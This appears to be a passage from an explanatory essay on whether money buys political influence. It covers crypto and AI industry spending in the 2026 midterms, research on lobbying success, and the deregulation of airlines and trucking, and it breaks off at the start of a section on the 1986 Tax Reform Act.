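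The largest crypto network, Fairshake, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows why this record is little evidence that its spending changed results. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A group that backs 80 certain winners and 20 candidates with even chances can expect about 90 wins even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

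Ohio's Senate races show how hard it is to tell from an election result whether campaign spending worked. After the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, claimed credit for removing him. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. Neither result shows whether the money made a difference, because nobody knows how either election would have gone without it. In Nebraska, the industry spent about $13.5 million against an independent candidate, and the incumbent it favoured kept his seat, but that could have happened anyway because the state usually elects Republicans.

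The AI industry funded both sides of the argument over its regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards in place, as WYSU (2026) reported. By late June, groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million and groups favouring stronger safety rules nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). This spending is closer to Becker's contest between rival groups than to the import limit.

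Much of that money went on one contest. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing figures from *The Intercept*, reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, the author of a state AI bill, in a New York primary, which he lost. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the AI groups' biggest bet in the general election failed and that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Democrats generally did well that year, so these defeats, like Fairshake's victories, are weak evidence about the effect of the money.

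The record on legislation is also mixed. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, report that lawmakers whom the crypto industry helped elect in 2024 later helped pass a law to promote stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. The industry's money may have bought their votes, or the industry may have supported candidates who already agreed with it, much like the financial industry's money before the 2008 bank rescue. In September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, a larger crypto bill the industry badly wanted.

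That vote came less than two months before the election, when a threat to spend against opponents should have been most frightening. The industry had the money to carry out the threat. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that its PACs had about $260 million available and spent just over $170 million of it. Some senators may have given way to the threat, but Democratic opposition was still enough to stop the bill.

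White argues that legislators' fear of the crypto groups gave those groups much of their power, and that the losses in November have weakened it. If fear was influencing votes, members who stay in Congress should now be less willing to support the industry's bills. Researchers could test this by comparing the same members' votes before and after the election, especially for members whose party and constituents gave them no other reason to change their minds.

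## Lobbying: does the better-funded side win?

American firms and other groups spend more than $3 billion a year on lobbying, according to *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015). Lobbying means trying to persuade officials directly, usually through paid representatives. If organised groups beat broad ones, as the theories expect, the side with more money and lobbyists should usually win.

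### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

Researchers who study famous fights or bills that reached a vote miss the lobbying that led nowhere. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by sampling what lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations from the reports that American lobbyists must file, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had most recently dealt with. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Only about half reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

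The researchers interviewed 315 people and grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, one seeking a change and one defending existing policy. About 40 per cent of the 2,221 participants were government officials, such as a committee chair promoting a bill. The researchers added up each side's resources, such as lobbying spending, campaign contributions, members, financial assets and former officials working as lobbyists. They then followed each issue for about four years.

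Policy did not change at all on 58 of the 98 issues. It changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. The side with more resources won about as often as it would have by tossing a coin:

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% |
| Members | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% |
| Business assets and income | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% |

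Baumgartner and colleagues write that if money bought influence, the better-funded side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. But the win rate for the side that spent more on lobbying comes from only 64 issues, so it has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The result rules out a true rate of 80 percent but not 60 percent.

Money also matters more in their fuller analysis, which measures each side's resources relative to its opponents' and allows for factors such as the position of the president's administration. Defenders of existing policy had a 76 per cent chance of keeping it for two years if their relative resources were low (the 20th percentile) and a 94 per cent chance if they were high (the 80th). For challengers, the chance of winning at least a modest change rose from 17 to 32 per cent between the same percentiles. After four years, the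 advantage of having more resources was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

The publisher's summary on Chicago Reference says that resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. That is compatible with the challengers' chances nearly doubling, because even well-funded challengers usually failed and many other things affected the result. The most important of these was the administration. When it pushed for a change, the chance that existing policy would survive two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent.

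Business won nine of the eleven issues on which it opposed unions, but only nine of the sixteen on which it opposed coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

### Why money predicted so little

One reason a single group's wealth predicts little about whether it wins is that rich and poor groups often work together. Telephone companies paid for the whole campaign against a 3 per cent tax on phone bills, but they recruited consumer groups to make it look more sympathetic. Everyone on a side wins or loses together, so a poor group with rich allies has the same record as they do. This doesn't explain why the combined wealth of a side also predicts little.

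Competition is the better explanation for that. When one side organises, its opponents usually do too, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing policy kept it on six of the seven issues where they had a large advantage. Challengers with a large advantage won a change on five of twelve issues, about the same rate as across all 98.

Groups also spend more when they are in danger of losing. Suppose the producers who benefit from the import limit spend $1 million in quiet years and always keep the limit, but spend $10 million when repeal threatens and keep it half the time. They lose only in years when they spend the most, even if they would have lost every repeal fight without that spending. A researcher who only compares resources with results cannot tell this case from one in which the money has no effect.

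Baumgartner and colleagues also argue that existing policy reflects past power. Their example is student loans, which banks made for a fee while the federal government guaranteed repayment. Bankers are better organised than students, but the programme already suited the bankers, so they had little more to ask for. If policy already reflects the balance of power, the next change could go in either direction, and resources will not predict which.

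This is plausible, but four years of data can't confirm it, and the study did not measure who was powerful when each policy was made. For a longer view, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still winning. The student loan programme was less secure than it looked. In 2010 Congress stopped new lending through the banks and had the government lend directly.

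### How status-quo bias helps and hurts organised groups

A bill's supporters have to win at every stage, while its opponents need to win only once. Suppose the import limit has to clear five hurdles, including committees, both houses and the president, and has a 70 per cent chance at each:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The producers will fail about five times out of six. But if they succeed, anyone who wants to repeal the limit will face the same hurdles and poor odds. Status-quo bias therefore makes both special favours and broad-interest laws hard to pass and, once passed, hard to repeal.

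Let p be the chance that Congress adopts the limit in any two-year term when it is not in force, and q the chance that Congress repeals it when it is. Over a long period:

share of time in force = p ÷ (p + q)

If the chances of adoption (p) and repeal (q) are both 17 per cent, the limit is in force half the time. The same is true if both are 2 per cent, but each spell then lasts about a century. So a bias that makes adoption and repeal equally difficult makes policies last longer without favouring either side in the long run. Organised groups gain when the bias is uneven. If p is 17 per cent but the producers can hold q down to 5 per cent, the limit is in force 77 per cent of the time.

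The existing law also affects what an industry needs from lobbying. A factory that can already pollute legally only needs new restrictions not to pass. Counting the laws that an industry has obtained would therefore miss much of what it gains from delay.

### Does policy follow the public or the affluent?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied the public's influence on policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and counted the major interest groups for and against it.

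They first estimated the influence of each group separately and then of all three together. A higher number means that a group's support did more to raise the chance of a change:

| | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens seem to influence policy, but that this influence almost disappears once the preferences of the affluent are taken into account. They concluded that ordinary people get the policies they want mainly when richer people or organised groups want them too. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their finding.

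The main statistical problem is that the two income groups usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group policy follows. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, puts the correlation between their preferences at 0.78, even after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. When he tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens' true influence was about 0.4, it estimated their influence at essentially zero in more than 20 per cent of trials. By his calculation, a true figure of 0.41 is about 40 per cent as likely as 0.03 to have produced the published result, so the evidence leans towards Gilens and Page, but not heavily.

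Bashir also found that the two income groups were on opposite sides in only 185 cases, about a tenth of the total, and that the middle got its way in 47 per cent of those cases. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, emphasised the same pattern. Peter Enns had argued in 2015 that the middle and the affluent also tend to rank proposals in a similar order, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle much of what it wanted.

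The middle could have won 47 per cent of its disagreements with the affluent without having any influence. Only a third of all the proposed changes happened, and when the two groups disagreed, the middle was more likely to be the one opposing change. Suppose the middle opposes change in 60 out of 100 disagreements, and the government ignores both groups. The middle will win about 40 of those 60, because two-thirds of proposed changes fail, and about 13 of the other 40, for a total of 53. The count shows that policy does not regularly go against the middle, but not that the middle has any control over it.

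Gilens and Page make a similar distinction in their defence. They call it "democracy by coincidence" when people get what they want only because the affluent agree. People can't count on getting their way if that agreement ends. *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012) had also looked separately at questions on which support among affluent and middle-income people differed by more than ten points. On those questions, policy still followed the affluent and had almost no relation to what middle-income people wanted. Bashir thinks tests like this are a better approach, but warns that some decisions appear several times in the data. For example, at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement count as separate victories for the wealthy.

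Critics also stress that citizens' and groups' preferences together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes in the model, and that 23 per cent of changes that neither income group favoured happened anyway. Gilens and Page acknowledged in their article that the 7 per cent figure is low. They could still point to a sizeable difference in the chance of adoption, from 18 per cent for a change that a fifth of the affluent supported to 45 per cent for one that four-fifths supported. The affluent can therefore have more influence than anyone else in the study without coming close to controlling policy.

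The result for interest groups seems to conflict with the 98-issue study, in which resources predicted little. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a few top groups do tend to win, while the total spending on the two sides cancels out. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found that it made no difference whether a side included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. The conflict may arise because Baumgartner and colleagues counted the powerful groups on each side without subtracting those on the other, whereas Gilens and Page used the balance between supporters and opponents.

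### When business loses in Europe

In *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007), Christine Mahoney compared 47 issues. American contests were more likely than European ones to end with one side, frequently business, winning everything, and less likely to end in compromise. Mahoney attributed this partly to American politicians' need to raise campaign money.

Business can also do worse than its opponents. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 proposals for European Union laws and found that business was less successful than citizen groups. The European Commission and Parliament often wanted more regulation, so business had to defend existing rules against the institutions that write new ones. Business did better on issues that caused little conflict.

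Part of the contrast with America comes from the choice of cases. The 98 American issues included many that Congress never took up, but the European sample began with proposals the Commission had already made. By then, the opponents of a new rule had lost their best chance to stop it. The European sample therefore excludes any cases where an industry persuaded the Commission not to propose a rule.

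Heike Klüver, in *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), compared what groups asked for with how the Commission's proposals changed after consultation. Groups did better when their whole coalition had more economic power, more public support and more information to offer. Business groups had no consistent advantage once she accounted for these factors.

Research on Germany suggests that unequal influence does not depend on American campaign finance. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer applied Gilens's approach to Germany and found that policy followed the preferences of better-off citizens much more closely than those of poorer ones. Private donations matter much less in German politics, so other causes, such as politicians' own backgrounds, probably explain part of the gap.

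### How a tiny effect can be worth buying

If lobbying changes so little, why do firms spend money on it? *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) examines this question using 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Many bills contain several unrelated policies, and a policy can move from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed in an energy bill and then passed as part of the 2008 bank rescue. Kang therefore used software to track each policy through every bill that contained it.

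Of the 538 policies in Kang's study, 45 became law. Kang estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points on average. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to each of the four industry coalitions studied. It was worth about $802 million to the coal coalition, whose average spending of $291,588 on a policy would pay for itself by shifting the chance of passing by less than 0.04 percentage points. Across the four coalitions, Kang estimates average returns of 137 to 152 per cent, or a profit of about $1.40 to $1.50 on each dollar spent.

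Tullock's puzzle about why so little money is spent on politics applies to lobbying too, and Kang's model suggests an answer, that the first dollars have most of the effect. In the model, spending $1,000 in favour of a policy raises its chances by at most 0.005 percentage points, and spending $3 million raises them by at most 0.05. For a policy worth $802 million, the expected benefit is therefore at most about $40,000 from the $1,000 and $400,000 from the $3 million. A high average return on lobbying does not mean that the next dollar will earn anything.

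Blocking a policy was much easier than passing one. The same $3 million could lower a policy's chances of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points, more than 20 times the most it could raise them. This fits the advantage that defenders had in the 98-issue study, but the gap disappeared when Kang used a different formula for how lobbying affects those chances.

The estimates depend heavily on the model. Lobbying reports show a group's total spending but not how it was divided among policies, so Kang inferred the split by assuming that groups spend in the way that profits them most. If they waste money, the true returns are lower. The model also predicts that about 5 per cent of policies would pass with no lobbying from these coalitions, but none of the 78 or so policies they ignored became law. Lobbying may matter more than the model implies, or lobbyists may avoid proposals they recognise as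 hopeless.

The effect can be much larger on one important bill. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009–10, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. They compared firms' share prices with the odds in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass. If a firm's shares fall by 1 per cent when the odds rise by ten percentage points, investors expect the bill to cost the firm about a tenth of its value. They matched these estimates to lobbying records and found average returns above 400 per cent, according to their summary on the website of EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* adds that firms expecting to lose from the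 bill lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain.

Investors also seem to value lobbying. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* examined a law that tightened the rules on lobbyists. After it passed, shares in firms that lobbied heavily fell 0.7 per cent relative to expectations over three days, and 1.4 per cent over 21 days.

Private returns are a poor measure of harm to the public. A firm may earn a large return by stopping a badly written rule, and its spending may only cancel out a rival's. But the estimates do show that lobbying need not be very influential for firms to pay for it. A firm with $800 million at stake has good reason to spend $300,000 on a very small chance of changing the outcome.

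### Influence over which issues arise

All three studies cover only issues that somebody had already raised. Lobbyists named the 98 issues, pollsters wrote the questions that Gilens and Page used, and members of Congress had introduced Kang's 538 policies. None of the studies can detect an industry's power to keep a proposal from ever coming up. For this reason, Kang warns that her results do not show what would happen if lobbying were banned.

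The 98 issues show some signs of this kind of influence. Businesses, trade associations and professional groups made up 74 per cent of the organisations that named an issue, but only 48 per cent of the groups that played a major part in the fights that followed. Citizen groups could join a fight more easily than start one. Americans most often named crime and the economy when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, while the lobbyists were busiest with health and the environment. None of the 98 issues was about raising the minimum wage or extending unemployment benefits. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, money does not lead to victory but "does assure a place in the Washington game."

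Some of the public's concerns may be missing from the lobbyists' list because poor people had nobody to raise them, which is Olson's explanation. The gap between the two lists therefore does not prove that anyone suppressed the missing issues. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping issues off the agenda is itself a form of power, but it is difficult to study issues that never reached the agenda.

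In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared places with similar pollution problems. East Chicago and Gary are neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel was by far the largest employer, did not do so until 1962. The company had hardly campaigned on the issue, and Crenson concluded that its reputation for power had been enough to discourage people from raising it. But a town with one main employer also has more reason to worry about jobs, so Gary's residents may have put up with the smoke by choice. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what residents wanted before anyone proposed a law.

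## Airline and trucking deregulation: broad interests against organised ones

For about forty years, the law favoured American airlines, trucking companies and their unions, and they had the advantage of defending rules already in force. Congress then passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978 and the Motor Carrier Act in July 1980, even though most of both industries opposed the changes. Millions of people stood to gain from lower fares and freight charges, but they had never organised to ask for them. The two acts are the best-known evidence against the economic theory of regulation, although Peltzman tried to show that the theory could explain them.

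### What the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled

Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1938, when the Depression had convinced many people that too much competition ruined businesses. The board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. The sixteen existing national airlines kept their routes automatically, and an airline that wanted to enter a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. Borenstein and Rose (2014) report in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* that in 1958 a single airline had at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes. On another 57, two airlines together had at least 90 per cent.

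The board had no power over most flights within a single state, so its critics could compare fares on those flights with the fares it regulated. In 1965 the law professor Michael Levine pointed out that Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The cheapest fare between Boston and Washington, only 59 miles farther apart, was $24.65.

High fares did not make the airlines especially profitable, because airlines that could not compete on price competed by adding flights, and many seats flew empty. The benefits of regulation were therefore spread among several groups. Business travellers got frequent flights and could usually find a seat at the last minute. Small towns got services that airlines had to fund from busier routes. Studies of pay after 1978 suggest that regulation had raised airline wages by 10 to 15 per cent. Much of the cost fell on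 people who flew occasionally, or who would have flown if fares had been lower.

### How the airlines lost their protection

In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, to run the staff of a minor subcommittee. According to the Hoover Institution, Breyer offered Kennedy a choice between investigating airline regulation and reforming government procedure after Watergate. Kennedy chose the airlines. At his hearings in 1975, only the industry and the CAB defended the system.

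Some of the board's staff had stopped believing in it. One of its lawyers, J. Michael Roach, once had to write the reasons for awarding a route when all he knew was the name of the chosen airline. He made the reasons up, and the board did not change a word. In July 1975 an internal study group recommended ending control over entry and fares within five years.

John Robson, the board's chairman under President Gerald Ford, began approving discount fares and more charter flights. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter gave the job to the economist Alfred Kahn, who went much further. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, Kahn (1986) recalls that he meant to move gradually but found that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved.

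Most airlines and the airline unions fought deregulation, but not very effectively. United, the largest airline, had endorsed it in 1975 because the CAB had given it almost no new routes for eight years. The pilots' union had no full-time lobbyists. Senator Howard Cannon, whose committee controlled the legislation, was doubtful at first but came to support it.

The Act ended federal control of routes and fares by 1983 and abolished the CAB by 1985. It also included a subsidy for flights to small towns. Congress expected to phase out the subsidy during the 1980s, but it was still in place when Borenstein and Rose wrote in 2014.

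### How the truckers lost theirs

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had regulated railways since 1887. In 1935 Congress extended the ICC's powers to trucks, partly because the railways, which were losing business to trucks, lobbied for it. Under this system, as Thomas Gale Moore describes it for Econlib, a new trucking company needed a certificate from the ICC and could rarely get one if an existing company objected. Truckers had to file their rates thirty days in advance, which gave competitors time to protest, and from 1948 they could legally fix rates together.

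A company could expand by buying another's operating rights, but the ICC read these rights literally. A company with the right to drive from Cleveland to Buffalo might buy the right to drive from Buffalo to Pittsburgh. It then had to carry freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter.

The restrictions benefited people inside the trucking industry. By the 1970s, the right to carry certain goods on certain routes sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and unionised drivers at regulated companies earned about 50 per cent more than comparable workers elsewhere. Customers paid higher prices as a result. Regulated rates for carrying cooked poultry, for example, were nearly 50 per cent higher than unregulated rates for fresh poultry.

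The American Trucking Associations, which represented the companies, and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, opposed reform. They had defeated earlier attempts, including President John Kennedy's 1962 proposal, which never got out of committee. Ford and Carter made more progress by appointing commissioners who favoured competition. In 1978 and 1979 the ICC began to relax its own rules. Status-quo bias then worked against the industry, which needed Congress to pass a bill to stop the commission from opening it further to competition.

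The Motor Carrier Act confirmed some of the ICC's changes and limited others. It passed the House by 367 votes to 13 and the Senate by 70 to 20, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2020). Those margins overstate the industry's defeat, since a legislator who sympathised with the truckers might well have preferred the bill to whatever the commission would have done without it. Mabley and Strack noted afterwards in *Deregulation* that the ICC still restricted entry and regulated prices, though much more loosely than before.

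### Economists, leaders and inflation

Many political scientists had believed that agencies, industries and congressional committees formed "iron triangles" that protected regulation from reform. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) studied airlines, trucking and telecommunications to find out why these alliances had failed to prevent reform. Notice & Comment's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas* quotes their observation that powerful industries, together with organised labour, "fought as hard as they could to protect their industries—and lost."

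Much of their explanation rests on the spread of the idea that this kind of regulation was wasteful. Economists agreed on this almost unanimously, and by the early 1970s a growing number of official reports made the same case. Deregulation appealed to politicians who agreed on little else. Liberals such as Kennedy could present it as protecting consumers from business, while conservatives could present it as reducing the size of government. Inflation then put both sides under pressure to do something about prices. They had no time to develop new policies, so they picked one that was ready.

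Altshuler, in *The politics of deregulation*, a later chapter with the same title as the book, adds that nobody expected deregulation to reduce inflation very much. Deregulation appealed because it would help a little without the damage that wage and price controls or tighter credit could do. The airlines were also convenient to start with, because the industry was fairly small and passengers could see what they were paying.

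Agreement among economists cannot have produced reform by itself. The economist Lucile Keyes had criticised the CAB's control of entry as early as 1949, and President Kennedy proposed similar ideas for freight in 1962 but failed to get them adopted. Inflation and the new appointments better explain why reform came in the late 1970s.

The reformers may also have acted partly out of self-interest. Edward Kennedy was preparing to run for president, and Robson later said that the job offered a rare chance to change something important. Both fit Wilson's description of political entrepreneurs. The strong version of public choice theory cannot easily explain why politicians expected to gain more from helping unorganised passengers than from pleasing the airlines.

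### Levine's revised public-interest theory

Levine (1981), whose comparison of fares had helped to start the debate, went further in *Revisionism Revised?*, arguing that Congress had been trying to serve the public in 1938 as well as in 1978, but had got it wrong the first time. Airlines were failing in the Depression, few people yet knew what long-term regulation did to an industry like trucking, and many trusted expert agencies. Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the 1938 bill, denied that it would protect existing airlines from new competition. Levine thought it simpler to believe that Congress was mistaken than that its members were all secretly working for the airlines.

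He needed a workable definition of the public interest, since few laws benefit everybody. He proposed that regulation is against the public interest if it reduces efficiency to enrich a group that is not widely thought to deserve special help. Industries may obtain such regulation by misleading Congress, but in his theory it does not last once its effects become well known. The cheap flights within California and Texas mattered because they let sceptical legislators see what the alternative looked like.

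Levine also stressed that the CAB had worked for its own abolition, which is hard to reconcile with theories in which officials seek bigger budgets and more power. Support for reform extended beyond Kahn, who could be seen as an unusual official because he had a university job to return to. Robson and Kahn's successor, Marvin Cohen, were practising lawyers, and many career staff also came to support reform.

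Almost any law fits Levine's theory. He can treat a good law as evidence that Congress serves the public and a bad one as a mistake that Congress has not yet corrected. To make the theory testable, he would have to say how long a mistake can last after researchers expose it. The airlines kept their protection for thirteen years after his article on California, and industries such as sugar have kept theirs for much longer despite similar criticism.

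### Peltzman's defence

Peltzman answered in 1989 that the economic theory of regulation can also predict deregulation. Producers have less reason to defend a rule that no longer earns them much, while their customers may still be paying heavily for it. He therefore checked whether deregulation had happened in industries where the gains from regulation had shrunk. This table gives his verdicts as Baily's *Summary of the Papers* reports them.

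| Industry | What had happened before deregulation | Does the case fit the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Trucks had taken business; by the early 1970s regulation was unprofitable and companies were going bankrupt | Yes |
| Airlines | Competition through extra flights had used up the gains | Yes |
| Trucking | Union drivers' wage premium was above 30 per cent and still growing | No |
| Long-distance telephones | Microwave technology had made competition possible | Doubtful; the public-interest view does better |
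| Stockbroking | Brokers were competing away their gains, and large investors were trading outside the exchange | Yes |
| Banking | Limits on interest rates were driving savers to unregulated rivals | Yes |
| Oil | A jump in world prices had upset the balance between producers and consumers | Yes |

The airlines' load factor, the share of seats they filled, fell from 63 per cent in the 1950s to 48 per cent in the early 1970s. As a simplified example of how this can affect profits, suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $4,800 to operate, however many people are on board, and the CAB sets the fare at $100. With 63 passengers, the airline makes $1,500. Its rival adds a flight to win some of those passengers, the airline adds one to win them back, and eventually each flight carries 48 people and only breaks even, though passengers still pay $100 each. If the CAB raises the fare to restore profits,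 the airlines add more flights.

According to Peltzman, regulation earned the airlines and their employees about 10 per cent of revenues until the late 1960s, but the companies' share had disappeared by 1978. Yet most of the companies fought to keep the system, which is odd if they were gaining nothing from it. They may have feared a change whose winners nobody could predict, and, as Peltzman acknowledged, their employees may still have been gaining. Both explanations are reasonable, but they weaken the test, because shrinking profits did not persuade most airlines to stop defending regulation.

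Trucking is a more serious problem for him. He suggested that the companies, unlike their drivers, were doing badly because they spent so much competing for business and were losing some customers to the newly deregulated railways. He accepted that these explanations were not enough to save the theory. The high price of operating rights suggests that many companies were doing well. Borenstein and Rose cite estimates that firms carrying smaller loads earned rents of about 15 per cent of revenue from regulation.

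When Peltzman presented his paper, Levine and the economist Roger Noll disputed several of the cases he counted as successes. They said the railways had been losing money for years before deregulation, so the losses do not explain its timing. They also said the gains from regulating airlines and telephones were rising when reform came, which would make both industries as hard for the theory to explain as trucking. Noll added that Peltzman had compared his theory only with the old public-interest view, leaving out other theories of how political decisions are made. Doing better than one weak rival in most of seven cases is not a very demanding test of a theory.

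In a later article, *What caused airline deregulation*, Gary McDonnell concludes that economic pressure and economists' ideas both helped end the airlines' protection. He argues that falling profits pushed the CAB to protect the airlines more and more blatantly. It refused to consider applications from new companies, tried to arrange agreements to cut flights, and even regulated the amount of meat in a sandwich. This made the CAB easy to attack when the public already thought badly of government.

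That is a sensible reading of the airline case. But the bolder claim that economic pressure alone drives deregulation cannot explain why truckers lost protection that was still making them money. None of these accounts fully explains why reform reached such different industries at about the same time. Borenstein and Rose think there are too few such episodes to separate the causes.

### What happened to prices and pay

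Air fares per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by an average of 2.0 per cent a year in the ten years after 1978, slightly less than the 2.1 per cent a year in the ten years before. To measure the effect of deregulation, researchers therefore need to estimate what fares would have been without it.

One estimate uses the formula with which the CAB set fares in its last years, updated for changes in costs. In 2011, actual fares were about 26 per cent below the formula, which would mean a gain to passengers of about $31 billion that year. But Borenstein and Rose show how fragile this figure is. The formula assumes that airlines fill 55 per cent of their seats, whereas in 2011 they filled 83 per cent, or 51 per cent more. If four-fifths of an airline's costs stay the same however many passengers it carries, the cost per passenger on the fuller planes is:

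0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1.51 ≈ 0.73

The formula fare then falls by 27 per cent, which eliminates the whole gain. This correction probably understates the benefits of deregulation, because regulated fares were a main reason for the empty seats. In the early 1960s, airlines flying within California filled over 71 per cent of their seats, at least 15 percentage points more than the national airlines. But passengers did not share the gains evenly. Fares fell most on long routes, and nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare.

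Freight rates raise the same difficulty. Moore reports that rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 per cent after inflation between 1977 and 1982. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites a study by Clifford Winston and colleagues that linked deregulation to a fall of only 3 per cent for full loads and 17 per cent for smaller ones by 1985. Those falls were still worth about $6.8 billion a year to customers in 1977 dollars. Deliveries also became faster and more reliable, which let factories and shops keep less stock.

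The truckers' losses are easier to see. Operating rights that had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars became almost worthless, because anyone could now get a certificate. A company that had recently bought its rights at full price lost that money without having made much extra profit, which helps explain why the industry fought deregulation so hard. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled in ten years, to over 40,000 in 1990.

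Many of the new firms hired non-union drivers, and the unionised share of the trucking workforce fell from around 60 per cent in the late 1970s to 28 per cent by 1985. Drivers' pay fell by over 10 per cent relative to wages across the economy. Moore says they still earned more than comparable workers elsewhere, while the GW Regulatory Studies Center says they lost their premium over workers in other highly unionised industries. Both can be true, since the comparison groups differ. Either way, the drivers suffered a large and lasting loss even though they were well organised.

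### The dispute over airline concentration

Deregulation brought new airlines into the market at first, but most of them soon failed or merged. Between 2008 and 2013, eight large airlines became four, which now have about three-quarters of the American market, as Joel Rose reported in *Airline consolidation now rules the skies. Has it been good for passengers?* (2026).

Hepner and McGee conclude that deregulation was a mistake and want the government to set fares and routes again. They stress that fares were already falling before 1978. This undermines the simplest case for deregulation, but it does not show that fares would have kept falling under the CAB, since much of the earlier decline came from the arrival of jets. Hepner and McGee also argue that regulation would stop the cycle of price wars, bankruptcies and mergers. Congress accepted much the same argument in 1938, and the board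 it created kept new national airlines out for forty years.

GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, gives the critics some support. Three especially rigorous studies found that fares rose by between 1 and 8 per cent after mergers on routes that both airlines had served. Yet average fares, including estimated charges for extras such as bags, were lower in 2024 than in 2007, before most of the mergers, and very cheap airlines had a larger presence. These findings are compatible because a merger can raise fares on routes where it removes a competitor while new competition lowers them elsewhere.

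GAO's figures stop in 2024, and low-cost airlines have since lost ground. Spirit, one of the best known, shut down in May 2026, eliminating about 17,000 jobs. Axios' *Spirit Airlines blame game is going strong* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials blamed the previous administration for blocking Spirit's sale to JetBlue, while Spirit blamed higher fuel prices caused by war with Iran. In *How to Think About Spirit's Failure*, Sitaraman (2026) argues that an industry whose companies can survive only through mergers and bailouts is really a public utility. In *Written Testimony of Kristian Stout*, Stout (2026) told a congressional hearing in June that existing regulation was part of the problem because it makes capacity scarce and hurts small airlines most.

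The critics may be right that passengers need more protection from the large airlines. But the airlines got their present position mainly through mergers and bankruptcies, not by persuading Congress to bring back the CAB. The 1978 Act's deregulation of fares and routes has lasted nearly fifty years.

### The Tax Reform Act of 1986

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was another famous defeat for organised interests, but it proved much less durable than deregulation. It cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent and the corporate rate from 46 to 34 per cent. To pay for this, Congress removed or reduced many tax breaks that particular industries had won. As with deregulation, economists had long recommended the change, and leaders of both parties wanted credit for it. Senator Bob Packwood, who had co-sponsored the trucking bill, steered the tax bill through the Senate.

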